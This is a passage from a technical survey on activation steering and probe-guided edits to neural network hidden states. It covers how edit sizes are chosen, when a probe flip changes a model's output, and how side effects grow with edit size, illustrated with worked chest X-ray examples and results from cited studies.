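They fitted a logistic probe to the hidden states at layer 48, labelling each trial by whether the model had taken the gamble. They then added t·u to the hidden state and searched for values of t that would move the switching point to chosen targets. The resulting switching points ranged from about 30 to 200 tokens and missed their targets by about 2 tokens on average. The switching point was much harder to control precisely with prompts. A model told to be "barely risky" behaved as before, while one told to be "slightly risky" gambled for as little as 20 to 25 tokens.

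The search would work even if the direction did not represent an attitude to risk. During data collection, n varied between trials, and the model mostly gambled when n was large. The probe could therefore have learned to detect a large prize. Moving along that direction would make the model act as if the prize were bigger, which would also lower the switching point. Hitting the target confirms that the size is right for this game, but we need other evidence to tell whether the edit changes a general preference.

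Some targets may be unreachable with an edit of any size. In the ultimatum game, where the model decides whether to accept a share of 100 tokens, the targets ranged only from 30 to 60, and larger edits had diminishing effects at the extremes. The researchers also tried to control how creative the model's suggested uses for a brick were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Targets of 3 and 9 produced average scores of about 4.0 and 8.2, so raising the target by six points raised the average score by only about four. They conclude that creativity doesn't lie along a single direction. GPT-5 both labelled the probe's training examples and scored these results, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-5's preferences.

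Each candidate size requires a new response curve. The paper's other lottery experiments used 40 agents and prizes from 10 to 180 in steps of 5, which comes to 1,400 decisions per curve. If the switching point falls steadily as t grows, the researcher can keep halving the interval that contains the right size, and five more curves narrow it to a thirty-second of its original width. (Theory suggests a different search in two steps, which the section on damage to other outputs explains.)

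### Learning the size from example completions

Hsu and colleagues' method, CLAS, replaces the search over sizes with training. At each layer, the edit runs along a fixed unit vector from a probe, and its size is a linear function of the hidden state:

t = c·h + c₀.

The vector c and the number c₀ are separate from the probe's weights and bias. The formula covers several earlier rules. With c = 0, it gives a fixed shift. With c = −w/‖w‖ and c₀ = −b/‖w‖, it gives erasure, and doubling both gives reflection. With c = −w/‖w‖ and c₀ = (s* − b)/‖w‖, it moves every state to the score s*. Rules that leave some inputs unedited, such as MERA's, are zero on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, so a linear function can only approximate them.

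To learn c and c₀, the researchers used ten prompts per task, each paired with a completion that shows the wanted behaviour. For C++ programming, for example, each prompt is a problem that doesn't mention a language, and the completion is a solution in C++. Both c and c₀ start at zero, and training adjusts them at all layers to make the edited model more likely to produce the completions. The model's weights and the directions stay fixed.

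Training gave higher average accuracy over 11 tasks than a fixed shift for all four models and all three sources of direction. The smallest gain was 1.6 points (Llama-3.1-8B with the mean difference) and the largest was 21.4 (Qwen2.5-7B with the recursive feature machine). Training took between 68 and 218 seconds per task, and the grid search for a fixed size took 20 to 49 times as long. The search has to generate up to 1,024 tokens per prompt at every size, whereas training processes each prompt and completion in one forward and one backward pass. Training also gets more information from the ten examples because it uses every token of the completions, while the search uses only a score for each generated text.

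The size of the shift can vary within one text. Hsu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B fill in a structured form and shifted the sentiment of two fields in opposite directions, while a third field stayed an exact copy of the input. They found a fixed shift couldn't do this, because it moves the whole text one way.

The direction matters less when the size can vary so freely: in Llama-3.1-8B, c and c₀ together have about 131,000 entries across the layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed shift along random directions reached an average accuracy of 32%. CLAS along random directions reached 72%, more than the 65% of a fixed shift along the probe's direction. In the other three models, CLAS along random directions did worse than a fixed shift along the probe's direction, but still far better than a fixed shift along random directions. A successful CLAS edit is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the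 probe's direction to represent the concept. Part of what training learns may be a new way of producing the behaviour, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Hsu and colleagues also tested models edited for one task on all 11 tasks. The loss of accuracy depended strongly on which task they had edited for, and accuracy fell more on specialised tasks than on broad instruction following. CLAS was among the better methods at limiting these losses and avoided the severe ones that the two fine-tuning methods sometimes caused.

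### Scaling one strength by the input

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues take less from the outputs. In their gated method, DSAS, an edit along u has the size

t = λ·g(h),

where λ is the common strength and g(h) is the gate's probability. The gate's probe distinguishes inputs with the unwanted behaviour from a control set, which contains inputs that the edit should leave alone. Because labels for single tokens are rarely available, the researchers train the gate on the average hidden state of each text and then apply it to each token.

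In the X-ray example, let the gate be the probability of "absent", so g is 0.88 for A, 0.9997 for B and 0.001 for C. With λ = 2, A moves by 1.76, B by 2.00 and C by 0.002. C barely moves, as intended, but A and B move by similar amounts even though B is four times as far from the boundary. Because λ is the same for every input, it must be large enough to move distant inputs like B across the boundary, and this moves A too far.

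Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use the control set to address a weakness they see in MERA, which assumes that the inputs to protect are the same kind as the texts the edit aims to produce. If the aim is to make a model refuse dangerous requests, for example, the target texts are refusals, but the inputs to protect are ordinary questions, which should get ordinary answers. They report less toxic text and better-preserved performance than with MERA. Hsu and colleagues, however, found no consistent gain over a fixed strength in their comparison.

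### Labels, model runs and new inputs

| Method | What the outputs determine | Examples needed | Model runs to set the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA | One threshold per task | About 3,000 labelled questions for the probes, 210–250 for calibration | The calibration set 11 times, up to 2,750 runs |
| Divergence limit | The largest permitted size | None for the size | One run per candidate size, plus one unedited |
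| Search for a behaviour | One size per target | None beyond the probe's | One response curve per candidate size |
| CLAS | A rule for the size at every layer | 10 completions per task, plus 50–200 labelled prompts for the direction | Repeated training passes over the 10 completions |
| DSAS | One common strength | A set with the unwanted behaviour and a control set | One evaluation per candidate strength |

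MERA's calibration runs took between ten minutes and an hour on the researchers' hardware. Calibration is needed only once per model and task, and the edits themselves then add almost no computing time. A divergence limit requires more computation for each new input.

Labels may be harder to get than computing time. Laguna and colleagues describe a doctor with a small validation set. If only 2% of X-rays show a fracture, 250 random X-rays contain about five, so an edit that helps only with those five could not meet MERA's requirement of 31 additional correct answers. The doctor would have to collect a calibration set with a higher proportion of fractures, and the measured gain would then apply to that mix of X-rays, not to her patients.

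A similar problem arises when the inputs change after calibration. Suppose an edit corrects 60% of the X-rays on which the network missed a fracture and introduces errors on 5% of the others. If the network missed fractures in 30% of the calibration X-rays, accuracy rises by 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 5 = 14.5 points, and the edit passes MERA's printed test. In a hospital where the network misses fractures in 5% of X-rays, the same edit lowers accuracy by 1.75 points. Hedström and colleagues' guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A divergence limit still holds because it is checked on each new input, but it limits only how much the next-token probabilities change, whether the change corrects a mistake or introduces one.

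## When a flipped probe also flips the model's prediction

Researchers who let the probe set the edit size, as in the minimal edit and the target-confidence rule, assume that later layers respond to the concept along roughly the same direction as the probe. If the layers do, moving a hidden state across the probe boundary should also bring it close to changing the model's prediction.

### The edit size that flips the output

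Suppose an X-ray network predicts "abnormal" when the linear score a·h + c is positive and "normal" otherwise. (This is the score r·h from the first section with a constant added and a in place of r.) Let m be the score of the unedited hidden state, which we can call its output margin. An edit of size t changes the margin to m + t(a·u). If m is negative and a·u is positive, the prediction flips when

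t > −m/(a·u).

If a·u is zero or negative, moving toward "fracture" never produces "abnormal", however far the state moves.

When ‖a‖ = 1, a·u is the cosine of the angle between a and u. Suppose input A has an output margin of −0.6. Its distance to the output boundary is 0.6 along a and 0.6/(a·u) along u.

| Cosine between a and u | Edit that brings A to the output boundary | Multiple of A's distance to the probe boundary |
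|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 15 |
| 0 or less | none | – |

A's minimal edit has length 0.4, which is too short to flip the prediction even with perfect alignment. A target confidence of 0.95 moves A by 0.99 and flips the prediction if the cosine is above 0.61. A target of 0.9999 moves it by 2.24, and the cosine then only has to be above 0.27. Stricter targets can make up for some misalignment. But Galeone and colleagues point out that two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Flipping A's prediction would then take an edit of length about 30, which would work only if the cosine were positive.

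The linear score is exact in at least one case. When a language model chooses between two words, the difference between their scores is a linear function of the last hidden state, and a is the wanted word's output weights minus the rival's. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) prove that an edit of length t raises this difference most, by t‖a‖, when it points along a. They also consider an edit along the wanted word's output weights alone, which raises the difference by t‖a‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between those weights and a. If θ exceeds 90 degrees, the edit raises the rival word's score by more than the wanted word's. The same formula gives the effect of an edit along a probe's weights, if θ is instead the angle between the probe's weights and a.

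A good probe can point in a different direction from a because it has to cancel out irrelevant variation. Suppose the first entry of h records a fracture plus the brightness of the image, and the second records brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). If the later layers use only the first entry, a is (1, 0), and the cosine between the probe's weights and a is 0.71. Part of every edit then changes the second entry, which doesn't affect the prediction.

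Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this weakens steering in three language models. They compared directions ranging from a probe that corrects for such variation to the plain difference between the group means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did at the same level of side effect. For sentiment, it did about as well as the mean difference. They could predict which directions would steer best in all six combinations of model and concept by assuming that only the part of an edit along the mean difference affects behaviour.

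### Nonlinear later layers

In most networks the output margin isn't linear in h. We can still take a to be the gradient of the margin at h, but this gradient differs between inputs and changes as the state moves. The same direction may raise the margin for one X-ray and lower it for another. The margin may also level off before it reaches zero, in which case moving h by −m/(a·u) along u doesn't flip the prediction.

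Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied how much this matters in language models. Let P be the total probability that a model gives to next words expressing a concept. They show that a small edit changes P by approximately the product of three quantities:

- capacity, which is how much the edit changes the scores of the possible next words relative to one another,
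- responsiveness, which equals √(P(1 − P)) and is small when P is close to 0 or 1,
- alignment, which is the correlation between the score changes and whether each word expresses the concept.

Capacity and alignment together correspond to a·u. Responsiveness captures how the probability curve flattens at both ends, so even a well-aligned edit can barely change P if the concept's words start out very unlikely.

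The tests covered 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, an edit meant to promote a concept could suppress it. The outputs were sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions, about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions, and these directions varied with the preceding text.

Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe weights. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to high-capacity directions, median steering performance rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. An ordinary probe can therefore have large weights in directions that hardly affect the output and add little to its accuracy.

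### Animal photographs and chest X-rays

Laguna and colleagues defined a measure of how much concept edits help a network, which they call intervenability. It is the average drop in prediction error when a user enters concept values:

intervenability = E[L(prediction before the edit, y) − L(prediction after the edit, y)],

where y is the correct label, L is the prediction loss, and E averages over inputs and over the concept values that the user enters. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy and an edit raises the probability of the correct label from 0.3 to 0.6. The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51, so this input contributes 0.69. An edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 contributes 1.39, even though a yes-or-no prediction would still be wrong. Intervenability is therefore not a flip rate. It also depends on the probe and the editing rule as well as on the network.

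Entering true concept values in the original networks improved the predictions on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, but not on MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Results were similar on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford.

The X-ray networks predicted whether an image showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels from radiologists' reports, such as edema and fracture. A fracture is a finding, so correcting "fracture" to "present" should move the prediction toward "finding". Irrelevant concepts are therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

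Laguna and colleagues suggest that the model relies only weakly on these concepts, but poor probes could also be the cause. The average AUROC for predicting the concepts was 0.74 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.99 on AwA2, so the X-ray edits may have moved the hidden states in badly estimated directions. Weak probes can't be the whole explanation, however, because correcting concepts still improved predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the concept AUROC was only 0.71.

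### Training the later layers on edited states

If the later layers don't respond to the edit, one can train them to. Laguna and colleagues take labelled validation examples, enter true values for some of the concepts and compute the edited hidden states with the λ objective described earlier. They then run the later layers on these states and adjust those layers' weights to reduce the prediction error. The earlier layers, the probe and the λ objective stay fixed, so a given correction produces the same edited state before and after training.

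This works because an edited state's position along w now carries information about the true concepts, so later layers that respond to that position make fewer errors. In the linear sketch, training increases a·u. If a·u rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the edit A needs falls from 6 to 1.2.

After this training, concept edits did improve the predictions on MIMIC-CXR, and they helped more than corrections helped a concept bottleneck model. AUROC without edits also rose, from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck model. On AwA2, the fine-tuned networks also overtook the bottleneck model. On synthetic data whose concepts fully determined the label, they roughly matched it, and edits still helped when the researchers cut the validation set to 0.5% of its original size.

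The extra training data alone doesn't explain these gains. Laguna and colleagues also used the validation examples to train the network to predict concepts and labels together, and to train later layers that take the concept values as additional inputs. On the X-rays, these alternatives were ineffective or harmful.

Fine-tuning solves the doctor's problem, because the network now uses the findings she enters. But it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether the original network used fractures in its predictions, because fine-tuning may have created the dependence she measures.

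### Checking an edit with a second probe

When an edit's size is calculated from a probe, the algebra guarantees that the edit will flip that probe's prediction, as with RAPTOR's perfect success rate. A separately trained probe is a better check, because the edit may exploit quirks of the first one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) bases two measures on such validation probes.

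Completeness measures how thoroughly the edit changed the intended property. For a property with two values, let q be the probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value after the edit. The completeness of a flip is q. For erasure, where the ideal is q = 0.5, completeness is 1 − 2|q − 0.5|. A minimal edit brings the probe used to make the edit to a probability of 0.5, so if the validation probe agreed, a flip's completeness would be only 0.5.

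Selectivity measures how little the edit changed another property. If the validation probe for that property gives a probability of p before the edit and p' after it, selectivity is

1 − |p' − p|/max(p, 1 − p).

The denominator is the largest possible change from p. For example, a change from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a selectivity of 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine average completeness C and average selectivity S into a reliability score, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

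One experiment tested edits to hidden states in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys … the door", the model should choose "locks" over "lock" because "boy" is singular. The edits were meant to change the subject's grammatical number without changing that of the other noun, "keys". The validation probes were trained on different sentences from the probes used to make the edits, and in those sentences the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were unrelated.

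INLP (from *Null It Out*) and the related method RLACE erase the property. AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP but moves the hidden state to the opposite side of their boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe and limit how much each entry of h can change. The table gives each method's last-layer results at the strength that made the method most reliable.

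| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | flip, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | flip, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | flip, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | flip, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Edits that changed the validation probe's prediction more completely generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Unedited, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. At most strengths, AlterRep flipped nearly every prediction, lowering accuracy to almost zero. The nonlinear edits could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were less selective.

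This is the best case for treating a probe flip as a sign of an output flip, but the conditions were favourable. Canby and colleagues measured the change in BERT's predictions only for edits at the last layer, where little computation remains, and English grammar makes the verb depend on the property they edited. A chest X-ray network edited halfway through has neither advantage. At layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12, the nonlinear edits were more reliable than AlterRep's linear ones, so a linear edit that fails at a middle layer may need a curved path rather than a larger t.

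Khorasani and colleagues used the same measures to test edits that need no probe. Their method moves the hidden state along the gradient of the wanted word's score minus the original word's score. It was more reliable than the earlier methods they compared it with, in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

### Predicting the switching point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how a model's behaviour changes as an edit grows. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Before each question, the prompt contained N similar questions with the answers that the persona would give. They also added t times the mean difference between hidden states for persona-matching and other answers.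 With P as the probability of the persona's answer, their model of the behaviour is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = kt + β + γN^(1 − α).

β is the log-odds without an edit or examples, k is the change in log-odds per unit of edit, and γ and α describe the diminishing effect of further examples. For a fixed prompt length, the last two terms form an output margin m, and k plays the role of a·u. The model switches to the persona when P passes 0.5, at t = −m/k, the threshold derived above.

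Suppose m = −3 and k = 1.5, so the switch comes at t = 2. The probability of the persona's answer is 0.18 at t = 1 and 0.82 at t = 3, so most of the change happens within this short range. If examples in the prompt raise m to −1.5, the switch comes at t = 1.

The measured curves had this S shape for multipliers between −3 and 3 for three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants and then predicted the probabilities at multipliers left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured values. They also predicted how many examples the model needs before it switches at each edit size, with correlations of 0.97 in both the Llama model and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

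So the switching point is predictable, but k and β came from measurements of the output rather than from a probe. The model also describes averages over many random prompts, so it doesn't give the edit size that a particular input needs.

At larger multipliers the pattern broke down, and P moved toward 0.5 no matter how many examples the prompt contained. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.5. An edit that raises P from 0.02 to 0.5 may therefore have switched half the answers to the persona's, or it may have broken the model. If −m/k lies beyond the range where the curve holds, a larger edit won't cause the switch.

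Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including that the model may represent the concept nonlinearly, that the direction may be poorly constructed, and that the model may lack the concept.

### Too small an edit or an unused direction

When the probe flips and the output doesn't, the edit may have been too small, or the later layers may not use its direction. The flip rate is zero in both cases, but the output margin distinguishes them. A researcher can move the hidden state a small distance ε each way along u and compute

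slope = [m(h + εu) − m(h − εu)]/(2ε),

where m(·) is the output margin for that state. This estimates a·u, which she can also get from a single gradient calculation. If the slope is clearly positive, the edit was too small, and −m/slope is a first guess at the right size. If it is negative, a larger edit will make things worse. If it is no larger than the slopes along random directions, the network makes little use of u at that layer.

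The margin should be a score or log-odds, not a probability. Suppose an edit raises the log-odds of the wanted answer from −7 to −5. The edit has covered two sevenths of the distance to a flip, but it looks like a failure if judged by probability, which rises only from 0.001 to 0.007.

Because later layers are nonlinear, the slope at the starting point isn't conclusive. The researcher should also measure the margin as t grows, until the output breaks down. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment with code fences, the edit removed the fences from none of the answers at strengths below 2.5 and from all of them above 3.5. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect. A single test at a strength of 2 would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't use the direction.

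In the experiment with questions about invented things, moving along the mean difference produced more fabricated answers, and a larger edit would not have helped. But rotating a detecting direction 15 degrees toward one built to produce refusals raised refusals on the harder questions from 13% to 60%. In the linear sketch, reducing the angle to the vector a from 83 to 68 degrees triples the cosine, from 0.12 to 0.37.

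They warn against using the angle between the detecting and controlling directions to predict whether steering will work. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine was near chance level both for behaviours they could steer and for those they couldn't. The angle that matters is the one with the gradient of the output margin, which a direction chosen by a researcher may not match.

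*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a quick screening test that applies the model's output layer directly to the intermediate hidden state. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, steering worked better when this linear readout could already identify the concept. Steering had no effect on concepts that were present in the hidden state but not aligned with the output.

An edit along the gradient of the output margin is a useful control. If it flips the prediction when it is the same size as the concept edit, then an edit of that size at that layer can change the output. But it would flip the prediction whether or not the network represents fractures, so it provides no evidence about the concept.

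The tool-calling experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues show both patterns. On When2Call, larger shifts suppressed many more calls in Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the smaller shifts were too small. In GLM-Z1-9B, larger shifts suppressed hardly any more calls, so the size of the shift was probably not the obstacle.

The chest X-ray results don't settle which explanation applies. At the default λ of 0.8, the edits may have been too short, or the network may not have responded to their direction. Fine-tuning could have succeeded in either case, since increasing a·u shortens the necessary edit whether a·u started at 0.1 or at zero. Measuring how the original network's "finding" score changes along the fracture direction would distinguish the two. A positive slope would justify trying a larger λ, while a flat one would mean that the network doesn't use this probe's direction. The network might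 still represent fractures in another direction that a better probe could find.

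## How damage to other outputs grows with the size of the edit

A larger edit may flip a prediction that a smaller one leaves unchanged, but it also changes more of the network's other outputs. The right size depends on how quickly that damage grows. Halving an edit halves the damage if damage grows in proportion to the edit's size, t, but cuts it to a quarter if damage grows with t². In the second case, one long edit does more damage than several short ones of the same total length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived this growth mathematically for a simplified language model and then measured it in real ones.

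### Next-word probabilities in a simplified model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the vocabulary into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, and assume that every text the model has to continue is about a single concept. A token has one fixed probability after texts about its own concept and a lower one after all other texts. Each text has its own hidden state, which training can place anywhere, and the score of each next token is a linear function of that state. A real language model has further layers between most edited states and the output. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. They also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

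The edit is α times the mean difference between texts with and without the concept, so t is α times the length of that difference. Because the scores are linear in the hidden state, each unit of edit changes the score of token z by a fixed amount, k_z. If p_z is the token's original probability, its probability after the edit is

p_z(t) = p_z·e^(k_z·t) / Σ_y p_y·e^(k_y·t).

Suppose the model completes X-ray reports and has a vocabulary of four words. After texts about healthy bones, the next word is "fracture" 5% of the time, "break" 15%, "blurry" 20% and "normal" 60%. After texts about injuries, the probabilities are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. If the mean difference has length 1, an edit of t = 1 turns the first set of probabilities into the second. Each unit of edit therefore multiplies the weights of the four words by 6, 2, 1 and 1/3, and the softmax rescales the results to sum to 100%. The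 table starts from a text about healthy bones.

| Edit size t | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fracture" | 0.0% | 5% | 13.9% | 30% | 67.5% | 88.4% |
| "break" | 0.7% | 15% | 24.1% | 30% | 22.5% | 9.8% |
| "blurry" | 3.5% | 20% | 22.7% | 20% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| "normal" | 95.8% | 60% | 39.3% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Both injury words | 0.7% | 20% | 38.0% | 60% | 90% | 98.2% |

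"Break" belongs to the target concept, yet its probability rises and then falls. The derivative of the formula explains why:

dp_z/dt = p_z(t)·(k_z − k̄(t)),

where k̄(t) is the average of k over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. A word gains probability as long as its k is above this average. The average itself keeps rising, because the edit shifts probability toward words with a high k. It passes the k of "blurry" near t = 0.5 and that of "break" near t = 1.2. Only the word with the highest k gains at every size, and only the one with the lowest k loses at every size.

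Under the assumptions, k is positive for words of the target concept and zero or negative for all others, so words of other concepts peak at smaller edits than target words do. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there may be a useful range of edit sizes in which the model favours the target concept but has not yet collapsed onto one or two words.

The total probability of the target concept rises with t, because its log-odds change at a rate equal to the average k inside the concept minus the average k outside it, and this difference is always positive. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, though not an exactly logistic one, because both averages change with t.

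"Blurry" shows what happens to an unrelated concept. Its k is zero, so its score never changes, but its probability still falls toward zero for large edits in either direction. Probabilities must add up to one, so an edit can lower a word's probability just by raising another word's score. According to the theorem, this happens to every concept that contains neither the word with the highest k nor the one with the lowest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write after the theorem that such a concept returns to its original probability, but in their formula and its proof the probability goes to zero. An earlier theory by Park and colleagues predicted that the probabilities of other concepts would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the theories disagree because they make different assumptions and measure a concept's presence differently.

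### Why the loss grows with the square of a small edit

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It averages −ln p over the tokens that actually come next, where p is the probability the model gave them, so a higher value means worse predictions. For one text in the simplified model, an edit raises it by

ΔCE(t) = ln(Σ_y p_y·e^(k_y·t)) − t·Σ_z p_z·k_z.

The slope of this curve is k̄(t) − k̄(0), which is zero at t = 0. There is no linear term because the unedited model is already optimal: its probabilities match the data, so it sits at the bottom of a bowl, and a small step in any direction barely raises the loss. The curvature at that point is the variance of k, which gives

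ΔCE(t) ≈ ½·Var(k)·t².

Over the whole training set, the coefficient is the average of these variances, weighted by how often each text occurs. In the X-ray example, the variance is 0.74. The loss rises by 0.004 at t = 0.1 and by 0.016 at t = 0.2, about four times as much.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall depends on the assumption of perfect training. Suppose that real reports say "fracture" 10% of the time and "normal" 55%, while the model still gives them 5% and 60%. The slope of the loss at t = 0 is then −0.14, so a small edit toward injuries corrects part of the model's mistake. An edit of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.013, and the loss stays below its original value until t reaches about 0.35. The accuracy gains that Hedström and colleagues measured are possible for the same reason.

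The quadratic growth also applies only to the loss. The probability of a particular word changes roughly in proportion to the size of a small edit. For example, the probability of "normal" falls from 60% to 56% at t = 0.1 and to 52% at t = 0.2. A doctor who relies on one output could therefore see a substantial change from an edit that hardly affects the average loss.

### Edits so large that the prompt stops mattering

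In the simplified model, the loss keeps rising as the edit grows, eventually in proportion to t. Real language models behave differently because they rescale their hidden states. They are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the edit is still present after the last layer. The final state is

h + t·u + R(t),

where R(t) is everything the later layers add. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so R(t) stays below a fixed limit however large t becomes. The model also rescales the final state before it computes the scores. If h and R(t) together have length 10 and t is 1,000, the final state points within 0.6 degrees of u, whatever the prompt was.

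Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the edit applies to every token, the next-word probabilities approach a limit that depends only on u as t grows. The model then gives the same answer to every prompt, and its loss levels off. So if the loss has stopped rising with t, the edit may have already destroyed the model's ability to respond to its input.

### Tests on eleven models and a two-step search

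Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, they had another model write 500 texts expressing it. In most experiments, they compared these with 500 texts that the tested model wrote from an empty prompt.

In all the models, the loss on a million tokens of web text rose in a U shape around t = 0 and levelled off for large edits, as predicted. Accuracy on MMLU also fell as the edit toward "evil" grew. The probabilities of single words usually rose and fell as predicted, and a few words dominated at the largest edit sizes. When the concept was joy, these included "happiness" and "laughter". Edits to early layers fitted the theory less well, and the words that came to dominate after these edits were often unrelated to the concept.

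The S-shaped curve for the target concept held in most cases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether generated texts expressed the concept. In some cases the share of such texts dropped in the middle of the range of edit sizes because the edited model produced mostly punctuation. In one small Gemma model, an early peak for "evil" appeared because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter instruction removed most of that peak. The original instruction also allowed any word linked to the concept to count, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score doesn't mean the text was usable.

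Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest using the theory to search for an edit size in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest size at which the model shows no clear signs of degeneration, such as a few tokens taking almost all the probability or the output hardly depending on the prompt. Below that size, she then picks the edit that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the rise in the loss within a chosen limit. They don't report testing this procedure.

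The squared law can shorten the second step. If an edit of size 1 raises the loss by 0.01 and the budget is 0.04, the first size to try is √(0.04/0.01) = 2. She still has to measure the loss at that size, because the law holds only for small edits.

### Target and control sentences in BERT

Average loss combines intended and unintended changes. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) separated them by applying the same kind of edit to sentences it should affect and to sentences it should not. The method is AlterRep, one of the edits in the comparison by Canby and colleagues described above.

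They studied sentences such as "The skater the officers love … happy", in which BERT has to choose between "is" and "are". The correct choice is "is", because the missing verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love" and agrees with "skater". If BERT treats the verb as part of the clause, it should choose "are" to agree with "officers".

AlterRep uses the repeated projections from *Null It Out* to fit eight probes that detect whether a word is inside a relative clause. The probes' directions are at right angles to one another. The method then splits the hidden state of the missing verb into components along these directions and a remainder, which it leaves unchanged. To make the verb appear to be inside the clause, AlterRep reverses every component that points to "outside" and multiplies all eight by a strength α.

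For a single probe with b = 0, a score s on the unwanted side becomes −αs. At α = 1, the hidden state lands on its mirror point, as in reflection. At α = 4, it lands four times as far out, so the edit is five times as long as the minimal edit. A state that is already on the wanted side also moves, unless α = 1. For the X-rays from the running example, with "present" as the wanted value, the sizes are:

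| α | Edit to A | Edit to B | Edit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 9.8 |

At α = 4, which Ravfogel and colleagues used in their main experiments, the edit toward "inside" raised BERT's error rate on the target sentences by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8%. They define the error rate as the wrong verb form's share of the total probability BERT gives to "is" and "are". The largest effect came from editing the seventh of twelve layers. The opposite edit lowered the error rate by at most 2 points, since BERT rarely made mistakes to begin with. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, it lowered the error rate by up to 16 points.

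The control sentences either had no relative clause, as in "The officer … nice", or had two nouns of the same number, so confusing the nouns would not change the verb. At α = 4, errors on these sentences did not change significantly. Edits along eight random directions caused only very small changes in BERT-base, and these did not follow the predicted pattern.

Ravfogel and colleagues then varied α while keeping the directions the same. The pattern stayed similar up to moderate values of α. At α = 6, and more so at α = 8, errors also rose on control sentences without relative clauses, though much less than on the target sentences.

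This could mean that damage begins only once the edit exceeds a certain size, but smoothly growing damage would look much the same. For a state that crosses the boundary, raising α from 4 to 8 lengthens the edit from five to nine times the minimal edit. Under the squared law, the damage would be (9/5)² ≈ 3.2 times as large, so an effect too small to detect at α = 4 could become visible at α = 8. Distinguishing between these explanations would require more control sentences at the lower strengths.

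### Too weak, successful and too strong

A model's choice between two verbs can't show whether a longer text still makes sense. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.4 million answers from edited models and used GPT-5-nano to sort them into three groups. Under-steered answers lack the concept, successful answers contain it and still answer the prompt coherently, and over-steered answers no longer answer the prompt coherently. Human readers mostly agreed with these labels in a check of 600 answers.

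The data cover 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Each combination was tested at 45 strengths along the mean difference and 18 along a probe's weights. The data exclude cases in which the unedited answer already counted as a success.

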